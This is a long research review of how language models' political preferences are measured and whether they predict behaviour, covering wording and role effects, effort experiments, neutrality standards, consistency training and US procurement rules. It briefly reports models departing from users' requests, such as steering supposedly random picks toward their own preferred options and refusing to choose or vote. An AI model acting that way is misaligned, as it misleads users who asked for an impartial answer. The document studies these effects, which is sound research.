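The instructions had a larger effect on whether models answered. Phi 3.5 MoE took a side on 89% of questions under the reworded voter prompts, but on 30% when asked to answer as a language model. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the share fell from 58% to zero. The table leaves out the models that declined most often, so it can't show whether those models would have expressed the same views in both roles.

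The claim that ideology depends on the role rests mainly on differences between bills, cases and survey questions, so the material changed along with the role. Researchers could separate the two by having a model answer the same survey questions as a voter, a legislator and a justice. The robustness tests also didn't vary the user's politics, which can change answers much more than a neutral rewording does.

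### When the questionnaire changes

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared two ways of measuring the same models' politics in Switzerland. He gave 66 models Smartvote, an online questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. He also gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asked them to vote yes or no. He excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro from the main analysis because it almost always refused to vote.

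On Smartvote, the models agreed most with left-wing parties, and agreement generally fell from left to right. On the referendums, most models agreed more with parties in or near the center than with any others. The eight models agreed with the Social Democrats four percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on Smartvote, but 22 points less on the referendums.

A preference for the status quo may explain part of the change. Grok 4.20 voted no on 94% of the referendums and Mistral Large on 83%, and each model rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Barmettler notes that left-wing parties more often recommended change, so a model that rejects most proposals will agree with those parties less, whatever its position on a left–right scale.

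He attributes the difference mainly to Smartvote asking about abstract principles and the referendums about concrete trade-offs. But Smartvote also asks about specific policies, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and his Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against. The answer formats also differed, since Smartvote offered four levels of agreement and the referendums only yes or no. Asking about the same proposals in both formats would test his explanation more directly.

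The models may also have memorized the results. GPT-5.4's answers matched the outcome in 47 of the 48 referendums. Barmettler argues that memorized outcomes wouldn't determine which party a model agrees with. But if centrist parties were usually on the winning side, a model that reproduced the results would agree with those parties most. He found that models didn't match the outcome significantly less often in votes held after their release, though the two models he describes in detail had only eight such votes each.

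He also reports that a model's position on Smartvote didn't predict its lean in the referendums (a rank correlation of −0.25). With eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, and the models' Smartvote positions were very close together. The change in average agreement is therefore stronger evidence than the lack of correlation.

The language of the question can also change the result. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of the referendums, but Mistral Large did so on only 50%. Such differences may come from the translation rather than the model. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even official translations of a questionnaire may not measure exactly the same thing.

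The lean persists under other changes of questionnaire. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models the 62 statements of the Political Compass, 25 questions from a Pew typology of American voters and 1,540 from Pew's regular opinion surveys. All six models leaned left on all three sets of questions. But these are all opinion questionnaires, so the results don't show that the models would also lean left in referendums or votes on bills.

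A model's political score can change with the answer format even when the subject stays the same. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues matched multiple-choice answers with free-text answers from seven models, the scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the political scale in 70.6% of cases. In the other 29.4%, the scores fell on opposite sides or one was neutral, which a researcher using only one format would have missed.

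## Whether fitted preferences predict what a model does

A model could rank a carbon tax above a border wall however the question is worded and whoever asks it, yet give the same advice and write the same essays as a model with the opposite ranking. Whether such a model prefers the tax depends on whether a "preference" has to affect more than the model's pairwise answers.

### Two readings of "preference"

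A preference can mean either a summary of choices or an internal state that, together with beliefs, causes those choices. In the first sense, a model prefers a tax to another policy if it chooses the tax when offered both, whatever the reason.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends the second reading in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), mainly because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Romeo kills himself because he believes Juliet is dead, although he would rather live with her than die. We can therefore infer his preference from his choice only if we know what he believes. Similarly, a model might choose a carbon tax because it gives great weight to the climate, or because it expects the tax to cost little.

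In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), Franz Dietrich and Christian List agree with Hausman. They argue that economists should treat preferences as real mental states for the same reason that physicists treat electrons as real: the best available theories refer to them. On this view, choices are evidence of preferences but not the preferences themselves.

Johanna Thoma replies in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2021). She concedes that economists need to know something about a chooser's beliefs to say which options the chooser faces. But she argues that once they have described the options correctly, they can still treat preference as a pattern in choices.

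Language model researchers often adopt the first reading. For example, Aldahoul and colleagues use "LLM ideology" as shorthand for regular patterns in the positions a model expresses, much as political scientists infer a legislator's ideology from votes. Mazeika and colleagues go further and suggest that larger models "increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions".

If a preference is a summary of choices, researchers have recovered it once their ranking predicts new choices of the same kind. The held-out accuracy of about 92% for policies largely meets this standard. If a preference is an internal state, researchers also need to find something in the model that corresponds to the ranking, show that changing it changes the choices, and show that it affects behavior beyond the original questions. This wider behavior matters even if a preference is a summary of choices, because most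 people who hear that a model favors a carbon tax will expect this to affect more than its answers to forced choices.

### Signals inside the model

While a model reads the words "a national carbon tax", each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. A linear probe predicts the policy's utility as w·h + b, where researchers fit the weights w and the constant b on other outcomes. *Utility Engineering* shows that such probes can reconstruct much of a large model's ranking from its internal activity.

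That information need not cause the choices. If a model mostly prefers left-wing policies, a probe could predict its choices by detecting the party label, even if the model never uses that label when choosing. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes this problem for a model that prefers math problems, and proposes changing the context so that the model prefers other tasks. A probe that detects the model's evaluation should still predict its choices after the change, while one that detects the type of task should not.

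*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* reports a probe that passed this kind of test. In Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe's direction (the weights w) tracked the models' preferences between tasks as these shifted across prompts and situations. Pushing Gemma's internal activity along this direction, a technique called steering, also changed which task the model chose. Steering is much better evidence of a cause than prediction alone.

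The same direction predicted and steered choices when the model played other characters, including an evil one whose preferences tended to oppose the default assistant's. The direction may therefore represent what the current character would choose, rather than values the model keeps in every role. The experiment covered only tasks. A political version could steer a model toward preferring a carbon tax and check whether its advice and essays changed along with its pairwise answers.

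Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether fitted utilities predict free-text answers. One question asked which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, well above the 10% expected from choosing at random among ten paintings.

However, the question is still about what the model would prefer, so the test mainly shows that two ways of asking give similar answers. Fame could explain some of the agreement. A model might both name the museum's best-known painting and choose it in pairwise comparisons because that painting is the easiest to recall.

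### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the outcomes a model ranks highly motivate it to do better work. They fitted separate rankings for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in four domains: people saved by religion, people saved by country, animals saved by species, and U.S. policies. Five of the seven models ranked a total ban on abortion last among the policies, while DeepSeek and Kimi ranked a $2 trillion Green New Deal first.

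The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. In each of 8,400 comparisons, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged which text was better, in both orders and without seeing the outcomes.

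The researchers also ran three other comparisons to check that the quality of the texts could change and that the judges would notice.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a great effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are world-class" against "You are skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
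| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

A high-ranked outcome didn't reliably improve the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the effort instruction did in 25. The effort instruction also made essays 17 words longer on average and incident reports 66 words longer. Replacing a low-ranked outcome with a high-ranked one added 0.3 words to essays and 1.6 words to incident reports.

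These win rates leave out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between high- and low-ranked outcomes. Counting each tie as half a win would bring the 51.2% closer to 50%.

Zhou and Ackerman tested several other explanations. The models had room to improve, since the effort instruction easily beat the baseline, but texts written for high-ranked outcomes won only 48.6% of the time against that same baseline. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't produce an effect either. The models solved 57.7% of a set of programming problems with a high-ranked outcome at stake, 59.5% with a low-ranked one and 57.3% with none.

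A larger gap in utility also did not reliably produce a larger difference in quality, overall or within any domain. The 10% of comparisons with the largest gaps did have the highest win rate, 57.3%, which is almost three standard errors above 50% given the roughly 390 untied comparisons in that group. This could still be chance, because it is the highest of ten groups, but a small effect at the largest gaps is possible.

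Zhou and Ackerman used the same harmful causes for every model, all of which developers had probably trained models to oppose. The models wrote worse texts for these causes, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. Either a very low ranking does reduce effort, or training against harmful requests affects the writing regardless of ranking. Adding these causes to each model's ranking would help distinguish the two explanations, because only the first predicts the worst writing for the lowest-ranked causes.

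### Whether effort is a fair test

A professional translator who supports a carbon tax will probably translate a letter equally well for a client who opposes the tax. Her standards keep her political preferences out of her work, but she still has them. Developers similarly train models to be helpful regardless of who benefits, which could suppress any effect of the models' preferences on the quality of their work.

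The models may also not have believed the sponsor was real. A model that thinks the competition is fictional has no reason to write better for its favorite policy. But the models did react to promises of harmful outcomes, which is some evidence against this explanation.

The effort instruction is an imperfect comparison because it tells the model what to do. Its success shows that the models could write better when told to, but a model that preferred a policy might not write better to get it.

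Zhou and Ackerman's results are therefore good evidence that a high-ranked policy doesn't work as a general reward for these models. They are weaker evidence about tasks where the policy itself is the subject, such as advising a user how to vote. If a preference is only a summary of choices, the results don't count against its existence, but they limit what it can predict.

### Advice, refusals and supposedly random picks

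In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients (2,556 pairs) and ranked the recipients by the answers. In other queries, they then separately measured each model's advice, refusals and performance when a recipient was involved.

| Behavior | Relation to the model's ranking |
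|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Rank correlations of 0.94–0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among recipients | Rank correlations of 0.80–0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for low-ranked recipients (0.57–0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Slightly better for preferred recipients in two models, worse in one, no clear effect in two |
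| Completing multi-step tasks with software tools | No significant effect |

The correlations for advice are very high, but asking which recipient a user should support is almost the same as asking which one the model prefers. The refusals are more informative because the model doesn't state a preference when it refuses. But a recipient's controversial reputation could cause both its low rank and the refusals, and Slama and colleagues note that they didn't establish causation.

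The differences in reading accuracy were under one percentage point. The test with software tools used only ten recipients per model, so it could have missed a small effect. Overall, the results agree with Zhou and Ackerman's in that fitted preferences predicted what models recommended much better than how well the models worked.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that preferences affect other behavior. Models first rated 100 leisure activities in Los Angeles from 0 to 100. In new conversations, users who couldn't agree on a plan asked the model to pick one of two activities completely at random. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity.

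When GPT-5.5 could look up the exact time to make its choice random, the correlation fell only to 0.53, because the model often saw the time before deciding how to use it. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation was 0.14. At their highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias.

This is harder to dismiss as the same question asked twice, because the users wanted a random answer. But the picks may reflect the model's estimate of what would benefit the users. GPT-5.5's ratings of how much each activity would benefit them correlated with its picks at 0.80, almost as well as its preferences did. Betley and colleagues find that preferences usually explain the picks better across models, but they can't rule out the benefit explanation.

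In an exploratory experiment, they also asked models to send money using a tool that always failed. All the models tried more times for some recipients than for others. This appears to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's finding, although retrying a transfer and writing a good essay are different kinds of effort. The recipient is also part of the transfer task, whereas the sponsor's policy had nothing to do with the essay.

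Researchers could adapt the random-choice test to politics by asking a model to pick at random which of two policies a class should study. If the model picked the carbon tax over the border wall 80% of the time, and its picks for other pairs also followed its fitted ranking, the ranking would predict the model's choices even when it was told to choose at random.

### Principles, beliefs and concrete decisions

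A model's stated principles may not predict its decisions in particular cases. *Alignment Revisited* tested this with 23 general questions, each worded ten ways, and several concrete scenarios for each question. It compared how often a model endorsed a principle in general with how often the model followed that principle in the scenarios. The difference averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1.

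Some of this difference is probably noise. The share of heads in two sets of ten coin tosses differs by about 0.18 on average, so a model without a firm view would show a gap even if the scenarios had no effect. Some of the supposed deviations are also consistent with the model's stated views. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and chose to steer a car into one person to spare five. It declined when steering away would hit two people, but accepting one death to save five doesn't commit anyone to accepting two.

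Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to an average of 84% of the general questions in most categories but took sides in concrete scenarios. So a model that declines to endorse a political principle may still favor some policies that follow from it.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, address Hausman's point about beliefs directly. They asked models for both a decision and the probabilities of the relevant outcomes in four areas of medical diagnosis, then estimated the costs that would best explain the decisions. In a simple case, treating a patient is worthwhile if

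p × (cost of missing the disease) > (1 − p) × (cost of unnecessary treatment),

where p is the probability of disease. If a model treats at a probability of 20%, it must consider missing the disease at least four times as costly as unnecessary treatment. If it doesn't treat at 10%, it must consider it at most nine times as costly. Two models with the same values could make different decisions because they estimate different probabilities, and this method can detect that.

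Many of the models made fairly coherent decisions but were poor at describing the trade-offs those decisions implied, or at adopting different trade-offs when a user asked. Asking a model how it weighs climate against cost may therefore not reveal the weights behind its policy choices. A researcher could instead ask the model to forecast each policy's effects and check whether its choices change with those forecasts. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that such a method describes behavior and doesn't identify the internal mechanism that produces it.

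*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions and used them to predict the outcomes of games. It looked only at the final round of each game, where planning ahead can't explain a model's choice. The predictions still differed from the actual outcomes, most consistently for the model's own payoff. Preferences fitted to direct questions may not transfer fully to games, even when both concern money.

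### Whether a model's lean affects its users

Users mostly encounter a model's politics in conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues took political questions from real ChatGPT conversations and put them to five other models. Three further models judged each response, including ChatGPT's original one, and at least two had to agree on its label. For 883 conversations with valid judgments from all three, between 64% and 81% of each model's responses were neutral. The rest were more often liberal than conservative for every model, by 6.3 percentage points for ChatGPT's original responses and up to 23.5 points for Mistral Large 3.

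The models' responses in conversation leaned in the same direction as their survey answers, but the survey didn't predict the size of the lean well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the most conservative models on the survey, yet its responses in conversation leaned further left than those of Grok 4.1 Fast or DeepSeek V4 Flash. The judges agreed with one another only modestly.

To test whether these leans influence people, Aldahoul and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,523 U.S. participants. Each participant supported or opposed four proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before answering, most discussed the proposal with a model for three minutes. For each topic, the researchers chose models whose survey answers were among the most liberal or the most conservative. They told some models to argue for their side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

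Models instructed to argue a side moved participants toward that side by 10.6 percentage points more than models without such instructions. For models that behaved naturally, the estimated effect was −0.2 points and not statistically significant. The experiment was large enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

The experiment's conditions made it hard for a model's unprompted lean to persuade people. Conversations lasted only three minutes, and even the most conservative model available on a topic might not be far to the right. Many responses to real political questions were neutral, so many participants may also have received balanced answers. The results don't rule out effects from months of use or from much more one-sided models.

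The effect of steering isn't evidence of a preference, because a model can argue effectively for a side it ranks last. A fitted ranking describes how a model answers when it has to choose, but in this experiment the model's influence on users depended mostly on whether someone had told it to persuade them.

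## What each pattern implies for claims of neutrality or bias

A model that always chooses a carbon tax over a border wall is biased by some definitions and not by others. At least five standards of neutrality could apply:

- Indifference: the model rates the left's and the right's policies as equally good.
- Declining to choose: the model doesn't take a side between them.
- A centrist position: the model's ideal point is midway between the two sides.
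- Matching a population: the model chooses each policy as often as some group of people would, or sides with that group's majority.
- Even-handedness: the model treats matched requests from opposing political sides alike, for example by writing equally good essays for and against a carbon tax.

These standards often conflict. If 70% of Americans prefer one policy to another, a model can't both match them and be indifferent. A centrist model that prefers a $12 minimum wage to both $7.25 and $20 isn't indifferent. A model could also decline to choose between policies and still write better essays for one side, or have strong preferences and write equally good essays for both.

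Aldahoul and colleagues argue that "political neutrality itself is not well-defined", which leaves political bias undefined too. In statistics, bias is the gap between an estimate and the truth, but people don't agree on what the truth is in politics. They therefore compare models with voters and politicians instead of a neutral point.

Phan and colleagues define bias as inconsistency. They suggest that someone who hates cats isn't biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. By this definition, demanding more evidence from one political side than from the other is bias, but holding a strong political opinion isn't. The definition doesn't require a neutral position, although someone still has to decide which left-wing and right-wing subjects are comparable.

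Researchers can report useful results without settling this dispute. But the claim that a model is neutral means little until they name the standard.

### Three models with the same average

Suppose a researcher asks three models to choose between a left-wing and a right-wing policy in each of 200 pairs. Half the pairs concern health care and half concern policing. The researcher asks about every pair twice, once in the left's vocabulary and once in the right's. The table shows how often each model chooses the left-wing policy.

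| Model | Health care, left's wording | Health care, right's wording | Policing, left's wording | Policing, right's wording | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agreeable | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Divided | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A study that reported only the overall rate couldn't tell these models apart, yet they meet different standards.

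| Standard | Indifferent | Agreeable | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference between policies | Yes | No | No |
| Declining to choose | No | No | No |
| Centrist score overall | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Centrist score on each topic | Yes | Only averaged over wordings | No |
| Matching a public that splits evenly on every pair | Yes | Only averaged over wordings | No |
| Even-handedness | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

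None of the three can decline to choose when the choice is forced. If a neutral answer were available, the indifferent model might always choose it, as GPT-4o did when comparing lives in different countries.

The divided model matches the majority more often than the indifferent model if the public is divided in the same way. Suppose 65% of people prefer the left-wing option in every health care pair and 35% prefer the left-wing option in every policing pair. The divided model then picks the majority's option every time, while the indifferent model picks it half the time. But the indifferent model's choice probabilities are only 15 percentage points from the public's, while the divided model's are 35 points away. Researchers who want a model to match a population therefore have to decide whether it should match the majority's choice or the percentage of people who prefer each option.

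The pairwise answers don't show whether any of the three models is even-handed, because choosing between policies is a different task from helping people who support them. The agreeable model does treat the two sides alike in going along with each side's wording 90% of the time. That might satisfy someone who cares only about equal treatment, but it would not satisfy someone who wants each user to get a balanced answer.

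### The strongest claim each pattern supports

If a model's ranking of a list of policies is stable and favors the left under every wording and for every user tested, researchers can claim that the model leans left in forced choices from that list and isn't indifferent. They can call it left of center only if neither side's policies on the list are more extreme than the other's. The model could still match a population's preferences, because the public may favor the same policies.

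A stable ranking without a lean shows only that the model favors neither side across the whole list. The divided model also has such a ranking. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the models they tested appear moderate because their strongly partisan positions offset each other across topics. A user who asks only about policing sees one of those positions without the one that offsets it. A claim that a model is centrist should therefore include its score on each topic.

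When answers form cycles beyond what chance would produce, no single ranking explains them, but the model could still lean strongly to one side. Suppose it compares three left-wing policies and three right-wing ones. Its choices form a cycle within each side, but it picks the left-wing policy in all nine comparisons between the sides. Only 2 of the 20 triads are cyclic. The cycles prevent us from identifying the model's favorite policy, but its answers still show that it favors the left.

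A model might need cycles to match a population. In Condorcet's example, three groups with different rankings produce a majority cycle. A model designed to match the shares of a public divided this way would have the same cycle, because its answers would be a mixture of the groups' rankings.

Position effects support the claim that any preference a model has is too weak to determine its answer in that format. The model may be indifferent, or it may have a small lean that shows up only across many pairs. If being shown first adds 2 to the log odds of choosing a policy and being left-wing adds 0.2, the model will choose the left-wing policy 52% of the time, averaged over both orders. Researchers would struggle to distinguish that from 50% in any one pair. If the same advantage holds in 500 pairs with 20 answers each, the excess over 50% is about six standard errors.

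If answers follow the wording or the user's politics, researchers can claim that the model has no fixed lean on those questions. Its average then depends on who is asking. The agreeable model chooses the left-wing option 50% of the time only if the questions use the left's and the right's terms equally often. If 60% of questions use the left's terms, the same model chooses the left-wing option 58% of the time.

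Inconsistent answers can be considered neutral if the model is indifferent, because each side then has an equal chance and nothing about the question affects the choice, but not if order, wording or the user's identity decides the answer, because whoever controls these controls the result. Even an indifferent model gives a one-sided answer to someone who asks only once. When answers vary a lot, failing to find a lean is weak evidence that none exists.

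### Equal treatment of matched topics

Researchers have to give a model tasks for both sides to find out whether it serves one better. Phan and colleagues wrote requests about 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. Each request asked the model to describe its subject as good, bad, right or wrong. Five phrasings of each request brought the total to 1,000 matched pairs per model.

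GPT-5.5 then judged the responses on two metrics:

- Sentiment Consistency: the judge reads both responses in a pair and looks for 38 techniques of slanted writing, such as adding caveats to only one side. It scores the pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias.
- Helpfulness Consistency: the judge reads each response separately and scores it as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful.

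Both metrics are necessary because a model can do well on one by failing the other. A model that hedges every answer treats both sides alike but helps neither, while a model that adopts whatever slant the request suggests is helpful but may use different rhetoric for each side.

The paper also used Anthropic's public even-handedness test, which checks whether a model helps with both of two opposing requests or declines both. The last column gives positions from forced choices between policies. A negative number means a position closer to that of simulated Democrats.

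| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Even-handedness | Policy position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% | −8.1 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% | −5.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% | −8.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% | – |
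| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% | −5.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% | +3.0 |

These results are the best evidence that a coherent lean in forced choices doesn't prove that a model serves users in a biased way. GPT-5.5 is almost the most left-wing model in the table but scores 90% on even-handedness. Grok 4.3 is closest to zero on the policy scale and has by far the lowest even-handedness score. Only five rows include both measures, and two of them are versions of one model, so they can't establish how the measures relate in general. Zero on the policy scale also isn't a neutral point.

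Claude's position combines its actual choices with its refusals, which the researchers recorded as 50–50 splits. This treats declining as indifference and probably moved Claude's score toward the middle. The researchers left out Gemini 3.1 Pro's position because the model almost always refused to choose when two policies were close.

Helpfulness Consistency averages helpfulness over all responses, so it doesn't directly compare the two sides. A score of 64.3% could mean that both sides were helped equally, or that one side was helped fully and the other only 28.6%. Higher scores leave less room for such a gap. At 95.1%, neither side can have received less than 90.2%.

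Sentiment Consistency is a fair test only if the paired subjects deserve similar treatment, which is doubtful for some of them. One pair matches systemic racism with rugged individualism. A sensible writer asked how good each is would give very different answers, because the left opposes systemic racism and considers it a serious problem. A perfect score therefore isn't necessarily desirable. The headline percentage also doesn't show which side benefits, so a low score alone doesn't establish a lean.

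As with forced choices, the results depend heavily on phrasing. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.6% for helpfulness when asked to argue that a subject is good or bad, but 38.9% when asked to "tell me how" good or bad the subject is. Grok 4.1 Fast's Sentiment Consistency was 71.0% with the first phrasing and 18.0% with the second.

Instructions alone mostly replaced one kind of failure with the other. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

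### Training for consistency

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to improve on both metrics at once. About 500 training prompts were questions about how good or bad one side's position is, and the model received more reward for more helpful answers. Another 500 or so were requests for information about a political subject, such as Nancy Pelosi. For each subject, Gemini 3.1 Pro had written two answers, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. A judge placed Qwen's answer on a five-point scale between the two, and answers at the midpoint received the most reward.

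The reward for these informational prompts was the balance score multiplied by a helpfulness score, which discouraged evasion. A balanced and helpful answer scored 12, a helpful answer with a mild slant scored 6, and a balanced answer that avoided the question scored 4.

After training, Qwen3-14B scored higher than every other model tested on both metrics. Its average across the two metrics was also the highest under three other judges, although its Sentiment Consistency was only 45.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge. One weakness is that the method defined "balanced" as halfway between two slanted answers from a single AI model. This brings a centrist standard into a method meant to produce equal treatment, and the paper acknowledges that the trained model would inherit any asymmetry between those answers.

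The model's pairwise choices shifted right from −8.1 to −5.0, about a sixth of the distance between the simulated Biden and the simulated Trump. The model remained much closer to the simulated Biden, although its even-handedness score was 98%. A model can therefore help both sides almost equally and still mostly choose one side's policies.

The researchers also used pairwise choices to estimate how much the model values the lives and wellbeing of people with different political orientations, relative to those of moderates. Before training, the values for each group and for moderates typically differed by a factor of about 28, and afterward by a factor of about 5. Such ratios can exaggerate small biases, but the drop suggests that the training changed more than the model's writing style.

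### Retraining toward a population

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues changed which options Llama 3.1 8B chooses by retraining it to match a simulated citizen assembly. In a real assembly, randomly selected citizens discuss an issue and make recommendations.

To build the simulated one, the researchers drew profiles from U.S. census data, including age, occupation, income and state. They assigned each profile to the Democrats or the Republicans with equal probability. Llama 3.3 70B then played six citizens for each of 12,746 questions, and each citizen voted for one of two outcomes. If a share p voted for the first outcome, training minimized

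−p log P(first) − (1 − p) log P(second),

where P is the model's probability of giving each answer. This expression is smallest when P(first) equals p, so the model learns to reproduce the vote shares.

On held-out questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The researchers also describe the model's shift on the political map as a visible reduction in bias. The experiment shows that developers can deliberately change a model's fitted preferences, and that the change extends to new questions.

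The result is weaker evidence that the model now represents Americans. The simulated citizens voted without discussion, so their votes are closer to a poll than to an assembly. Six votes also give only a rough estimate of public opinion. If the public splits evenly on a question, six randomly chosen voters will tie only 31% of the time.

The researchers' choices about party also affected the target. The assembly had no independents, and a citizen's party didn't depend on their job or where they lived. The prompt told the model not to assume far-left views for Democrats or moderate views for Republicans. Those instructions may correct for a lean in the simulator, but they also move the assembly to the right by an unknown amount. A developer who claims a model matches the public should check the model against surveys of real people.

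Consistency training and assembly retraining can differ in what they correct. If 70% of the public prefers a left-wing policy, assembly retraining will teach the model to choose it about 70% of the time. A model that always chooses it can still pass a test of matched requests, provided it helps both sides equally. Phan and colleagues consider the approaches compatible. They note that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the public's consensus, and suggest that developers could use a citizens' assembly to set a model's policy preferences.

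### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both published evaluations of political bias in 2025. As Phan and colleagues describe them, OpenAI's evaluation scores each response separately for five kinds of bias and doesn't compare how much help the model gives each side. Anthropic's is the even-handedness test in the table above, which also measures how often a model refuses and how often it presents opposing views unprompted.

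Pairwise preferences can't show whether a model would pass either evaluation. OpenAI's method scores rhetoric and Anthropic's compares the help a model gives, and a reply of "A" contains neither. A strong lean might be a reason to look more closely at a model's essays and advice, but Grok 4.3's results show that these should be checked even when a model's position is near the middle.

### Federal procurement rules

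In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". That December, the White House budget director explained to agencies how to apply it. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set out two principles that agencies must write into new contracts for language models:

- Truth-seeking: models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty.
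- Ideological neutrality: models must be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

The memo requires vendors to supply documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training and risks, and a way for users to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias evaluations, such as tests using pairs of prompts on political topics, but the memo sets no required test or passing score. It exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) has issued its own acquisition letter on the principles. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

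The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has since moved away from this language. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the agency's June 2026 draft standard contract clause still required contractors to follow the "unbiased AI principles". The privacy group EPIC and its coalition partners objected to a draft because it didn't define ideological neutrality or explain how to measure it.

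The final clause mostly drops the term, along with the ban on partisan judgments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend their use at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. Formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

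A lean in pairwise answers wouldn't by itself violate either set of rules. The memo prohibits developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments, and a ranking can't show whether a developer intended the lean. Training for accuracy might produce a lean. Phan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues in which training models to be truthful moved them to the left. If that holds for current models, the memo's two principles could conflict.

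A forced-choice question also asks the model for the judgment being measured. The memo allows partisan judgments that a user prompts, and GSA is concerned with ideological content that nobody asked for. A better test would give a model ordinary government work, such as summarizing public comments on a carbon tax, and check whether it added opinions or treated supporters and opponents differently.

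A balanced set of pairwise answers could not show compliance either. The agreeable model, which adopts the politics of each question, and the divided model, which takes an extreme position on every topic, would both pass a test based on the overall average. Because GSA's clause lets the government decide what to test, an agency could still include pairwise questions, but it would first have to specify what result counts as bias.

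Pairwise questions could be more useful for detecting changes in a model. Under GSA's clause, contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias in a model's output. Running the same policy pairs on every new version is cheap. If a model's position moved from −5.0 to −8.0, the contractor would have a good reason to test the new version with matched requests.
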